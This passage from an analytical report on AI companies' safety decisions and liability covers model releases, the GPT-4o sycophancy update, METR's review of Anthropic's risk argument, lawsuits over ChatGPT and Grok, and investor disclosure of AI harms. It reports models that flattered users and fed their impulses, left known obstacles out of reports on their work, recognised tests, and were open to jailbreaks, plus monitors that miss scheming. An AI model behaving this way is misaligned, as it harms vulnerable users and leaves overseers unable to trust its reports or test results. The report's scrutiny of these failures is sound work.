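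A model can also be released despite getting worse on some measures. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the new model was worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its refusals, and more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which weakens all the other results because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. OpenAI released the model after making it refuse more high-risk requests, which partly made up for its weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

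Outside testers got one weakness fixed before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, sent its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had already been refusing these requests, so the fix added a second barrier. No lawsuit or headline prompted the change, which makes it a fairly clear case of harm prevention.

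### The update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The chatbot praised users too readily, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's tests had missed the problem, but users noticed it within two days. OpenAI gave its account a week after the rollout in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

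The cause was how OpenAI trains its models. A model first learns from vast amounts of text, then OpenAI scores its answers and adjusts it to earn higher scores. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the new score, combined with other changes that had each looked helpful, had weakened the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

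Before the launch, OpenAI put the update through its usual checks. The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally had good results. In an A/B test, a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking help to do harm, although OpenAI also checked answers to questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

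Some of the expert staff who tried the model by hand said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The company therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's unease, and it later described its decision to go with the test results as wrong.

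An A/B test can record this kind of harm as a success. Suppose 10,000 people try both versions and 5,500 prefer the new one. Ten of the 10,000 are in crisis, and the new version encourages each of them to do something reckless. They will probably like being agreed with, so their preferences will probably count in favor of the new version.

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add tests for sycophancy and let some users try updates early. OpenAI acted on at least one of these promises. In the GPT-5 system card, published that August, it reported that sycophancy in a sample of real conversations had fallen by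 69% for free users and 75% for paying users, compared with the latest GPT-4o.

It is hard to say which aim drove the repair. OpenAI acted within days, before families began suing it over ChatGPT's conversations with people in distress, so legal risk was probably not the main pressure. But screenshots of the flattery had spread widely online, and people were ridiculing the company. The launch decision is easier to interpret. The tests that could stop it covered harm that a malicious user might do to others, but not harm that the chatbot might do to the person using it. When testers sensed a problem that no test covered, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure of customer satisfaction than to their concerns.

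### Who answers for a failure

In its account, OpenAI writes that "we" made the wrong call and names nobody. That fits a pattern in how AI companies write about safety. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 public documents on safety from three companies that make general-purpose chatbots. They used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how wording gives some people authority and plays down others' interests.

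De and colleagues found that the documents spread responsibility across companies, users and governments but left it unclear who was accountable when something went wrong. The companies presented governance mainly as a matter for their own committees and called for regulation selectively. They described risk as broad and urgent, to be managed through constant monitoring, simulated attacks by testers and gradual release. A company that relies on release to learn whether a product is safe is testing it on the public. De and colleagues argue that the documents' language makes the companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

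The GPT-4o update gives some support to that reading, since users found the problem and the company then decided how serious it was. However, the study is limited as evidence about release decisions because companies write public documents partly to persuade, and their wording may not match what happens in a launch meeting. The researchers also defined safety to include accountability, transparency and fair access, so a document focused on preventing injury would look incomplete to them. They studied only AI companies, so the results can't show whether an airline or a drug company would write differently.

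### Harms that have not happened

The strongest evidence that AI companies are doing more than managing liability is that they test whether their models could contribute to catastrophes that have not yet happened. Few lawsuits concern AI-assisted biological weapons, and the threat of lawsuits would be a weak incentive to prevent such an attack, because a company cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth.

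Suppose a disaster would cost the world $10 trillion, the company has assets of $100 billion, and a safeguard would cut the chance of the disaster by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to the public, but a company that thought only about damages would spend no more than $10 million on it. OpenAI runs its misbehaviour monitor whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, which it says takes significant computing power. This is probably more than the fear of damages would justify, although business customers also value an agent that doesn't delete their files.

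However, a small incident could also bring heavy regulation or drive away customers, and a reputation for caution helps to sell a model to a bank or a government. Looking at the tests alone isn't enough to distinguish these motives, so it helps to look at cases in which safety slowed the companies down.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds. It also requires a review each time a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to release. The pause looks like harm prevention because OpenAI acted on evidence of a hazard, before anyone outside the company had reported an injury. It came only 17 days after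 OpenAI published the Astra card, which described stricter isolation for its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said the delay did not follow any incident. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

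The delay may achieve little by itself, because smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Its value would come mainly from what Anthropic fixes in the meantime. Amodei also asked for laws that would bind Anthropic, including requiring outside testing and giving the government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules written to suit large companies would keep smaller rivals out. A company trying only to reduce its legal risk would be unlikely to ask for new legal duties, but it might if it expected to meet them more easily than its competitors.

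Both companies chose when to stop and when to start again. Their published safety frameworks would not have let outsiders require either pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each on 65 criteria, from how the company identifies risks to who makes decisions. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

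Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened commitments without clearly explaining why. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow.

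These scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down, as the pauses suggest. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But they calculated that a company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so inexperience explains only part of the gap.

The law may discourage clearer promises. California can fine large AI developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to stop training at a particular test score is much easier to break than a promise to "consider" stopping.

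### METR's review

An outside group has examined Anthropic's argument for safety in more detail than a published framework allows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had given them. It reasoned that the models were unlikely to be able to do much damage in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably catch some of the remaining dangers. It also listed weaknesses in this argument, including the possibility that the models recognised tests more often than Anthropic believed.

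METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its review of that argument in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

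A company concerned only with protecting itself would have little reason to show an outside reviewer like METR its unflattering examples and let the reviewer publish its conclusion. The public report, though, made the monitoring look better than it was. Some of the omissions may have been necessary, since a detailed list of what monitors miss would help anyone trying to evade them. But readers who had only the public report could not have reached METR's conclusion.

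An argument that relies on limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. Mowshowitz reports that in early November METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, after deciding that the model did not meet its threshold for automated AI research. Mowshowitz objected strongly. On November 10, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress after all, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

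## Harms from AI products after release, and how companies answered

Tests before a release cover only the dangers a company has thought of. OpenAI, for example, had no test for whether the model flattered users when it updated GPT-4o. After release, the company can see more of what it missed than anyone else can, because the conversations and images are on its servers. It can use these records to count the harm itself, or it can learn about the harm from a family's lawyer, a regulator or a newspaper.

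### Users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people talk to ChatGPT while they are in serious distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week:

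800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000.

OpenAI also looked for signs of psychosis or mania and of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It then tested two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, using an automated grader to check the replies against its guidelines.

| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | People a week | Acceptable replies, August model | Acceptable replies, October model |
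|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 77% | 91% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 50% | 97% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change significantly, because real cases are rare and software that catches most of them also flags people who are fine.

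The 1.2 million are people in distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily make any of them worse, and it may have helped some when nobody else was awake. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often ChatGPT answered such people badly. OpenAI published only the change, an estimated 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm in real use. If 10% of replies had been unsatisfactory before, 3.5% would be now, or 42,000 people a week if each of the 1.2 million got one relevant reply. If the old rate was 1%, the new figure would be 4,200.

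"Unsatisfactory" also means that a reply broke OpenAI's guidelines, which does not show that anyone was hurt. Clinicians helped write and check those guidelines, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time when grading replies.

The 27% is the most important number in the table because OpenAI had released that model to hundreds of millions of people before it had this test. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary conversations. The company had long checked for suicide and self-harm before a release, and the August model did better on those checks. It added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only with the October announcement.

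### The Raine lawsuit

By October OpenAI was already defending a lawsuit over a death. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 26. They allege that the chatbot validated his plans and helped him with them, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement by the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group on the family's side. Fortune (2025) reported a further allegation that OpenAI's systems recognised how serious the conversations had become and let them continue because the company put engagement first.

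A week after the suit, OpenAI announced a 120-day plan. It would send conversations showing acute distress to a model that followed the company's safety guidelines more consistently, and consult more than 90 doctors in 30 countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Parents would be able to limit how teenagers used the chatbot and receive an alert if it detected possible distress in a child, Carrier Management (2025) reported.

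The lawsuit probably set the timing of the changes, but some of the work must already have been under way, because recruiting doctors in 30 countries takes more than a week. The changes reduce the company's legal exposure because it can point to them in court. They also seem likely to help some users. The October test scores are evidence of that, although the company's own software graded the tests.

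OpenAI's answer to the Raines' complaint, filed in November, looks more clearly like liability management, which is the purpose of such a court filing, and the company has a real argument about cause. It said that the full chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused the death, that Adam had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals show that one safeguard was working, but it is hard to tell from them whether he was any safer, because the parents' complaint is about what ChatGPT told him in between.

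OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had broken the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

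A clause like that protects only the company, since a teenager in despair is unlikely to stop because of the terms of use. The word "unforeseeable" is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's estimate, published a month before, that over a million users a week showed signs of planning or intending suicide. Adam died before OpenAI made that estimate, but the company was already testing its models on such conversations.

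### Where the chatbot cases stand

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was the first to face this kind of lawsuit. Megan Garcia sued it in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims go ahead and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In November 2025 Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Two months later the company and Google, which had hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

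Closing the chats to minors, a year after Garcia sued, resembles Peloton's recall because it takes the hazard away from the people most at risk and loses the company customers. The settlements compensated the families, but they also kept a jury from deciding whether the product was defective, and evidence that a trial would have made public may never come out.

The cases against OpenAI are moving slowly. A California court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Raine among them. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' lead lawyers until August. OpenAI failed to stop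 a separate federal suit by the family of a man who killed his mother and himself, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

State governments have since sued too, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on October 14. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge in the eight complaints as making unfounded safety claims about a harmful product, especially to parents. The states cite dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and failures to discourage violence and suicide. They also say the product uses flattery and imitated emotion to keep users hooked, much as other plaintiffs had said of Meta's design features.

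The states' complaints draw partly on OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving autonomous agents and the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa brought a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. Like Meta's internal research, OpenAI's published accounts of its failures can be used against it in court.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is built into his social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could post a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. Grok often did, and the resulting image was public. The campaign group CCDH estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children.

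Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a minimum, but CCDH extrapolated it from a sample, so the true figure could be lower or higher. The 3 million probably includes some pictures of adults who consented. Even a small fraction of that total would be a very large amount of abuse from a feature a company chose to switch on.

X should have assessed the danger beforehand. It had published three of the yearly risk reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires, but none of them mentioned Grok. Vergnolle, who studied how the chatbot and the network fit together, argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so the law required X to cover it in the reports. X treated child protection in the reports mostly as a matter of checking users' ages. In one of them, it acknowledged that people who share child abuse material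 work hard to evade controls, but classed the spread of that material as a "low risk item".

BP's staff at Texas City had likewise recorded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario. Both companies had written a required document that reached the wrong conclusion about what later hurt people. X also got to decide which of its services its document covered.

Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that for most of 2025 Grok's developer had two or three people on the team responsible for preventing major harms. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

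Under pressure, X first limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, and the British government objected that this turned making unlawful images into a premium service. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, had contacted X on January 5, 2026, according to its February update (2026). It opened a formal investigation on January 12. By January 15, X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people, according to Ofcom's announcement of the case (2026).

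Ten days was a quick response, and the change must have spared many people, given how easy the tool had been to use. The quick change also shows that X could have acted before the images spread. The existing images could still hurt people because anyone could have saved a copy. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on Grok.

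Ofcom's case remains open. Ofcom's researchers planned to test X and Grok in February and March with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok*. Such testing is a better check than reading a company's risk assessment. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes one result, that accounts that had not proved their age could still reach pornography on X in certain circumstances. The flaw was unrelated to the Grok reports, and X fixed it immediately.

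In October Ofcom responded to that fix by setting aside its questions about children's access to harmful content and concentrating on illegal content. So the fix both protected children and narrowed Ofcom's investigation of X. Ofcom has not yet made a finding against X. It can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

British law was written mainly for services where users share content with each other, so it covers an image posted on X much better than one a chatbot makes privately for a single person. The EU has tried to close a similar gap with a ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect at the start of December 2026. Vergnolle thinks Europe needed to enforce its old rule more than it needed a new one. If regulators can't get results where the content is plainly illegal, she argues, they will struggle with disinformation or addictive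 design.

### The Tumbler Ridge warning

In the third case, the company did notice the danger. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, then five students and a staff member at the local school, and then herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that, according to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account and did not tell the police. She opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

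OpenAI's policy was to notify the police when conversations indicated "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and the company judged that the account did not meet that threshold. The families allege that its investigators disagreed and urged it to call the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. In September, people who were at the school filed thirty more complaints, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators.

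Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this. He said that the investigators report to him, that the head of global affairs had no part in the decision, and that public relations did not influence it. No court has decided who is right.

OpenAI needs some threshold for reporting users to the police. Suppose 50 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users are planning an attack, and software flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others. It would flag 45 attackers and about 8,000 people who were writing thrillers, venting or joking. If OpenAI sent every case to the police, they would find a real attacker about once in 180 visits. Some of those visits would frighten or endanger innocent people, and users in distress might stop confiding in the chatbot.

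That argument is strong for software but much weaker once trained people have read the conversations, as OpenAI's staff had. It also matters whom each mistake harms. A needless report loses OpenAI some of its users' trust. Before this case, a failure to report did the company almost no harm, because the victims were strangers to it. According to Global News, the plaintiffs go further and say that reporting was "a question of corporate survival" for OpenAI, since it would have exposed how often the company identifies its users as threats to life.

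Closing the account kept a dangerous user off OpenAI's product until she came back. *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting* (Energeticcity.ca, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs call the ban hollow because OpenAI told banned users how to open new accounts. The ban did not protect the people in the town, and it meant the company could no longer see what she was planning. An advertiser that moves its ads off an abusive page similarly solves only its own problem.

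OpenAI changed its rules following the shooting, after the press had revealed the earlier ban. In a letter to the Canadian government in February, it said it had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, would set up a direct contact with them, and was improving its detection of banned users who return. It added that it would have reported the account under the new criteria. Altman apologised to the town in April.

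If OpenAI applies the new criteria as described, they are a fairly direct form of harm prevention, though they will also lead to more reports about people who were never going to hurt anyone. British Columbia sued in California in September, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's claim that OpenAI had not delivered the reforms it promised. The province also argues that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is impossible to prove, because nobody knows how officers would have responded to a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack.

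OpenAI was less forthcoming once lawyers were involved. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said it had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). Premier David Eby accused it of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Kwon said the company was engaging in good faith with the legal process.

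The families' lawyers said they sued in California partly because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. CP24's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that in British Columbia, the estates of the murdered children could not sue OpenAI for damages at all, and most of their relatives could recover nothing. In Shavell's terms, OpenAI could expect to pay for almost none of the harm if it were sued there.

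OpenAI may owe nothing even in American courts. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI had flagged the account. As with Meta's research, the company would have been legally safer if it had not looked. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats. He objects that only people who profit from the technology currently examine its safety systems, according to Bond.

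### Research on products in use

The October estimate was unusual because AI companies publish far more about models than about what happens to the people who use them. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability. They compared the output of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities.

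The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, and gave less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues found large gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features, misinformation, and the use of AI in medicine and finance. Addictive features are close to what the states now accuse OpenAI of, and to what the Raines' lawyers mean by "engagement".

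A count of papers can't show what companies know privately. OpenAI clearly monitors conversations, since it flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and it published its estimate of users in distress on a web page rather than in a paper. But private knowledge doesn't help a doctor or a parent decide whether to trust a chatbot. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use the products, but this raises the same privacy problem as studying Instagram's messages.

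### Moving the cost elsewhere

A company can also reduce its exposure by arranging for someone else to pay, most cheaply through its terms of use. OpenAI relied on a clause limiting its liability when it answered the Raines' lawsuit, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025). Its standard consumer terms cap what it owes at $100 or the customer's payments over the past year, whichever is more. For someone who has paid $20 a month for a year, the cap is $240.

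The terms also send most disputes with American users to private arbitration unless the user opts out soon after signing up. Companies defend arbitration as faster and cheaper than a trial, which can be true for a billing dispute. In an injury case, arbitration keeps the evidence out of public view, so other families and regulators may not learn of a pattern. In 2025 a mother who had sued Character.AI told a Senate hearing that the company had pushed her into arbitration based on a contract her son accepted as a minor, and had argued that it owed at most $100. Character.AI denied seeking that limit.

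These clauses bind only people who agreed to them, which the students at Tumbler Ridge had not, and courts often let minors out of contracts. Judges can also refuse to extend a clause to other companies. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California would not let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration, though that was a competition dispute with no injury involved. Terms of use therefore protect companies much more reliably against claims over harm to adult customers than against claims over harm to children or bystanders.

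Insurers have been trying to avoid covering the same losses. In late 2025 several, including AIG and WR Berkley, asked American regulators for permission to sell business policies that exclude claims involving AI, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that became available in January 2026. A fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at the same time, which would be harder for an insurer to absorb than one very large claim.

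An insurance exclusion for AI gives a business a stronger reason to be careful with it, because the business would have to pay for any harm itself. If it can't pay, the injured person bears the loss. Under workers' compensation, insurers helped make factories safer by charging dangerous workplaces more. Exclusions remove that pressure, because an insurer that doesn't cover AI has no reason to work out which chatbots are safer.

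In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the RISE Act, which would protect AI developers from many civil lawsuits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their product and a client is harmed. To qualify, developers would have to publish a model card, which is similar to a system card, and the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. They would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. Lummis argued that professionals understand their own fields and should stay responsible for their advice, and that clear rules would encourage developers to be open about what their systems can't do. Neither house of Congress voted on the bill that year.

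A good argument for the bill is that the professional is often in a better position than the developer to catch a mistake. A doctor can check a dose against a reference book. But she can't see a flaw that appears once in 10,000 answers, and the developer, which sees all of them, would have less reason to look for it. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed an opposite bill, which would let people harmed by AI sue its developers under federal product liability law.

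The RISE Act would at least make publication a condition of protection, though the condition is easy to meet. A developer can publish a complete and accurate model card that lacks results from a test nobody has built. OpenAI's August model gave acceptable replies 27% of the time on a test that was not among the company's standard tests before October 2025.

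## Which AI harms companies report to investors

Developers largely decide what to put in a model card, but companies whose shares trade in the United States have less freedom over what they tell investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires them to describe their main risks every year and update that description each quarter. If the description is misleading, the SEC or investors can sue the company.

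The SEC has declined to write special disclosure rules for AI, so its general test applies. A company must disclose a risk that is financially material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. The company has to disclose a risk of harm to anyone else only if that harm could cost the company enough to be important to such an investor.

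The alternative, impact materiality, covers a company's effects on other people, even if those effects never cost the company anything. Double materiality requires companies to report both. The European Union has adopted it for sustainability reports, whose standards cover ten topics, such as climate change and workers, but none specifically about AI. In the earlier example of a faulty product, financial materiality concerns the $1.5 million in costs expected by the company that relied on disclaimers, and impact materiality concerns the $10 million of harm the fault did.

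Defenders of financial materiality argue that the difference fades over time, because a company that hurts people eventually loses money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Whose Risks Count?* by checking whether companies had told investors about the kinds of AI harm they were later involved in.

### Matching incidents to filings

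The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. They excluded 6,771 incidents that involved no company that files with the SEC and another 329 that lacked a filing before or after the event, which left 1,901.

Before an incident, a company can disclose only the type of harm that might happen, so the researchers sorted both incidents and passages from filings into 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 74 earlier lists. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Google's owner, Alphabet, disclosed the first type of risk in its filings before and after the incident,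 but disclosed the second in neither.

Two of Anthropic's Claude models labelled the incidents and passages. The main model had to support every label with a quotation. The other independently labelled a tenth of the incidents and every passage in which the main model had found an AI risk, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. A person also labelled 100 incidents and 100 passages. Agreement with the main model was 0.92 for incidents and 0.89 for passages on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

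| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it in the next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Did not disclose it in the next filing | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company disclosed neither before nor after the event. Companies that had left out a risk type seldom added it after the harm happened. They reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

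Even the 845 incidents in the first cell may have had little effect on what companies told investors. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. The incident counts as disclosed because Meta had warned investors in January about security weaknesses in its AI tools. Meta changed the wording in its next filing but added nothing about this kind of risk.

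### Who can make the company pay

The undisclosed share varied widely with the kind of harm:

| Kind of harm | Incidents of a type never disclosed | Who can make the company pay |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that fail, make errors or have security flaws | 33% | Customers, who can sue or leave |
| Fraud and scams | 42% | Victims, but platforms are often immune |
| Discrimination, loss of privacy | 55–64% | The people affected, who can complain or sue |
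| Concentration of power | 95% | Competition authorities |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 97% | Hardly anyone |
| Damage to the supply of reliable information | 100% | Hardly anyone |

Companies had disclosed the risk type, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures and 2% of harms to society (the last three rows). The gap doesn't arise only because different companies cause different harms, since it also appears within Alphabet, which had disclosed the type in advance for 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to society. Chance doesn't explain the gap either. When the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, 29% of harms to society matched an earlier disclosure, compared with 1% in the real data.

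Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether anyone can impose a cost on the company. A Tesla driver injured in a crash can sue, and Tesla had disclosed the risk type for 93% of its incidents before they happened. A reader who no longer finds independent news through a search engine has no claim against the search company, so the harm adds almost nothing to the company's expected cost.

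When companies disclosed a risk of their AI failing, they often described it as a risk to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the safety and failure category, the matching passages mentioned harm only to the company, through liability, fines, lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

This explanation fits the most and least reported harms better than those in between. People who suffer discrimination can sue, yet companies had not disclosed that risk in more than half of the cases. Scam victims can rarely recover anything from a platform, yet companies omitted scam risks less often, perhaps because scams also drive away customers. The researchers observed what companies wrote, not what the harms cost them, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company failed to disclose a real cost.

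Company size also affects what gets reported. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type in advance for 8 of its 150 incidents and Apple for 12 of its 72, although some of these incidents involved injured workers. Suppose an AI tool does $100 million of harm and its maker expects to pay a tenth of that. For a company that makes $60 billion in profit a year, as Meta did in 2025, the $10 million is about an hour and a half of profit, and no reasonable investor would sell over it. For a company that makes $50 million, it is a fifth of the year's profit. Only the smaller company would have to mention the harm, although people are harmed equally in both cases.

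The researchers suggest that public authorities could make harms to society financially material by fining companies for them. The European Union already has some of this power under the Digital Services Act, which lets it fine the largest platforms up to 6% of worldwide turnover and requires them to manage risks that include damage to elections and public debate. Yet 67 of the 70 harms to society since the start of 2024 were of a type the companies involved had not disclosed. The power to fine may not change companies' filings much until investors expect regulators to use it.

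### Disclosure since ChatGPT

Companies disclose far more about AI than they used to. The share of AI incidents of a type that companies had left out of their filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. For system failures, it fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. For discrimination and toxic content that harmed groups or society, it fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. This is good evidence that companies can start reporting a harm without a change in the materiality test, perhaps because lawsuits, new laws and public attention make the harm more expensive for them.

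However, incidents of undisclosed types stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter, while incidents of disclosed types rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70 in 2026. So the undisclosed share fell because most of the additional incidents were of types that companies had begun to mention.

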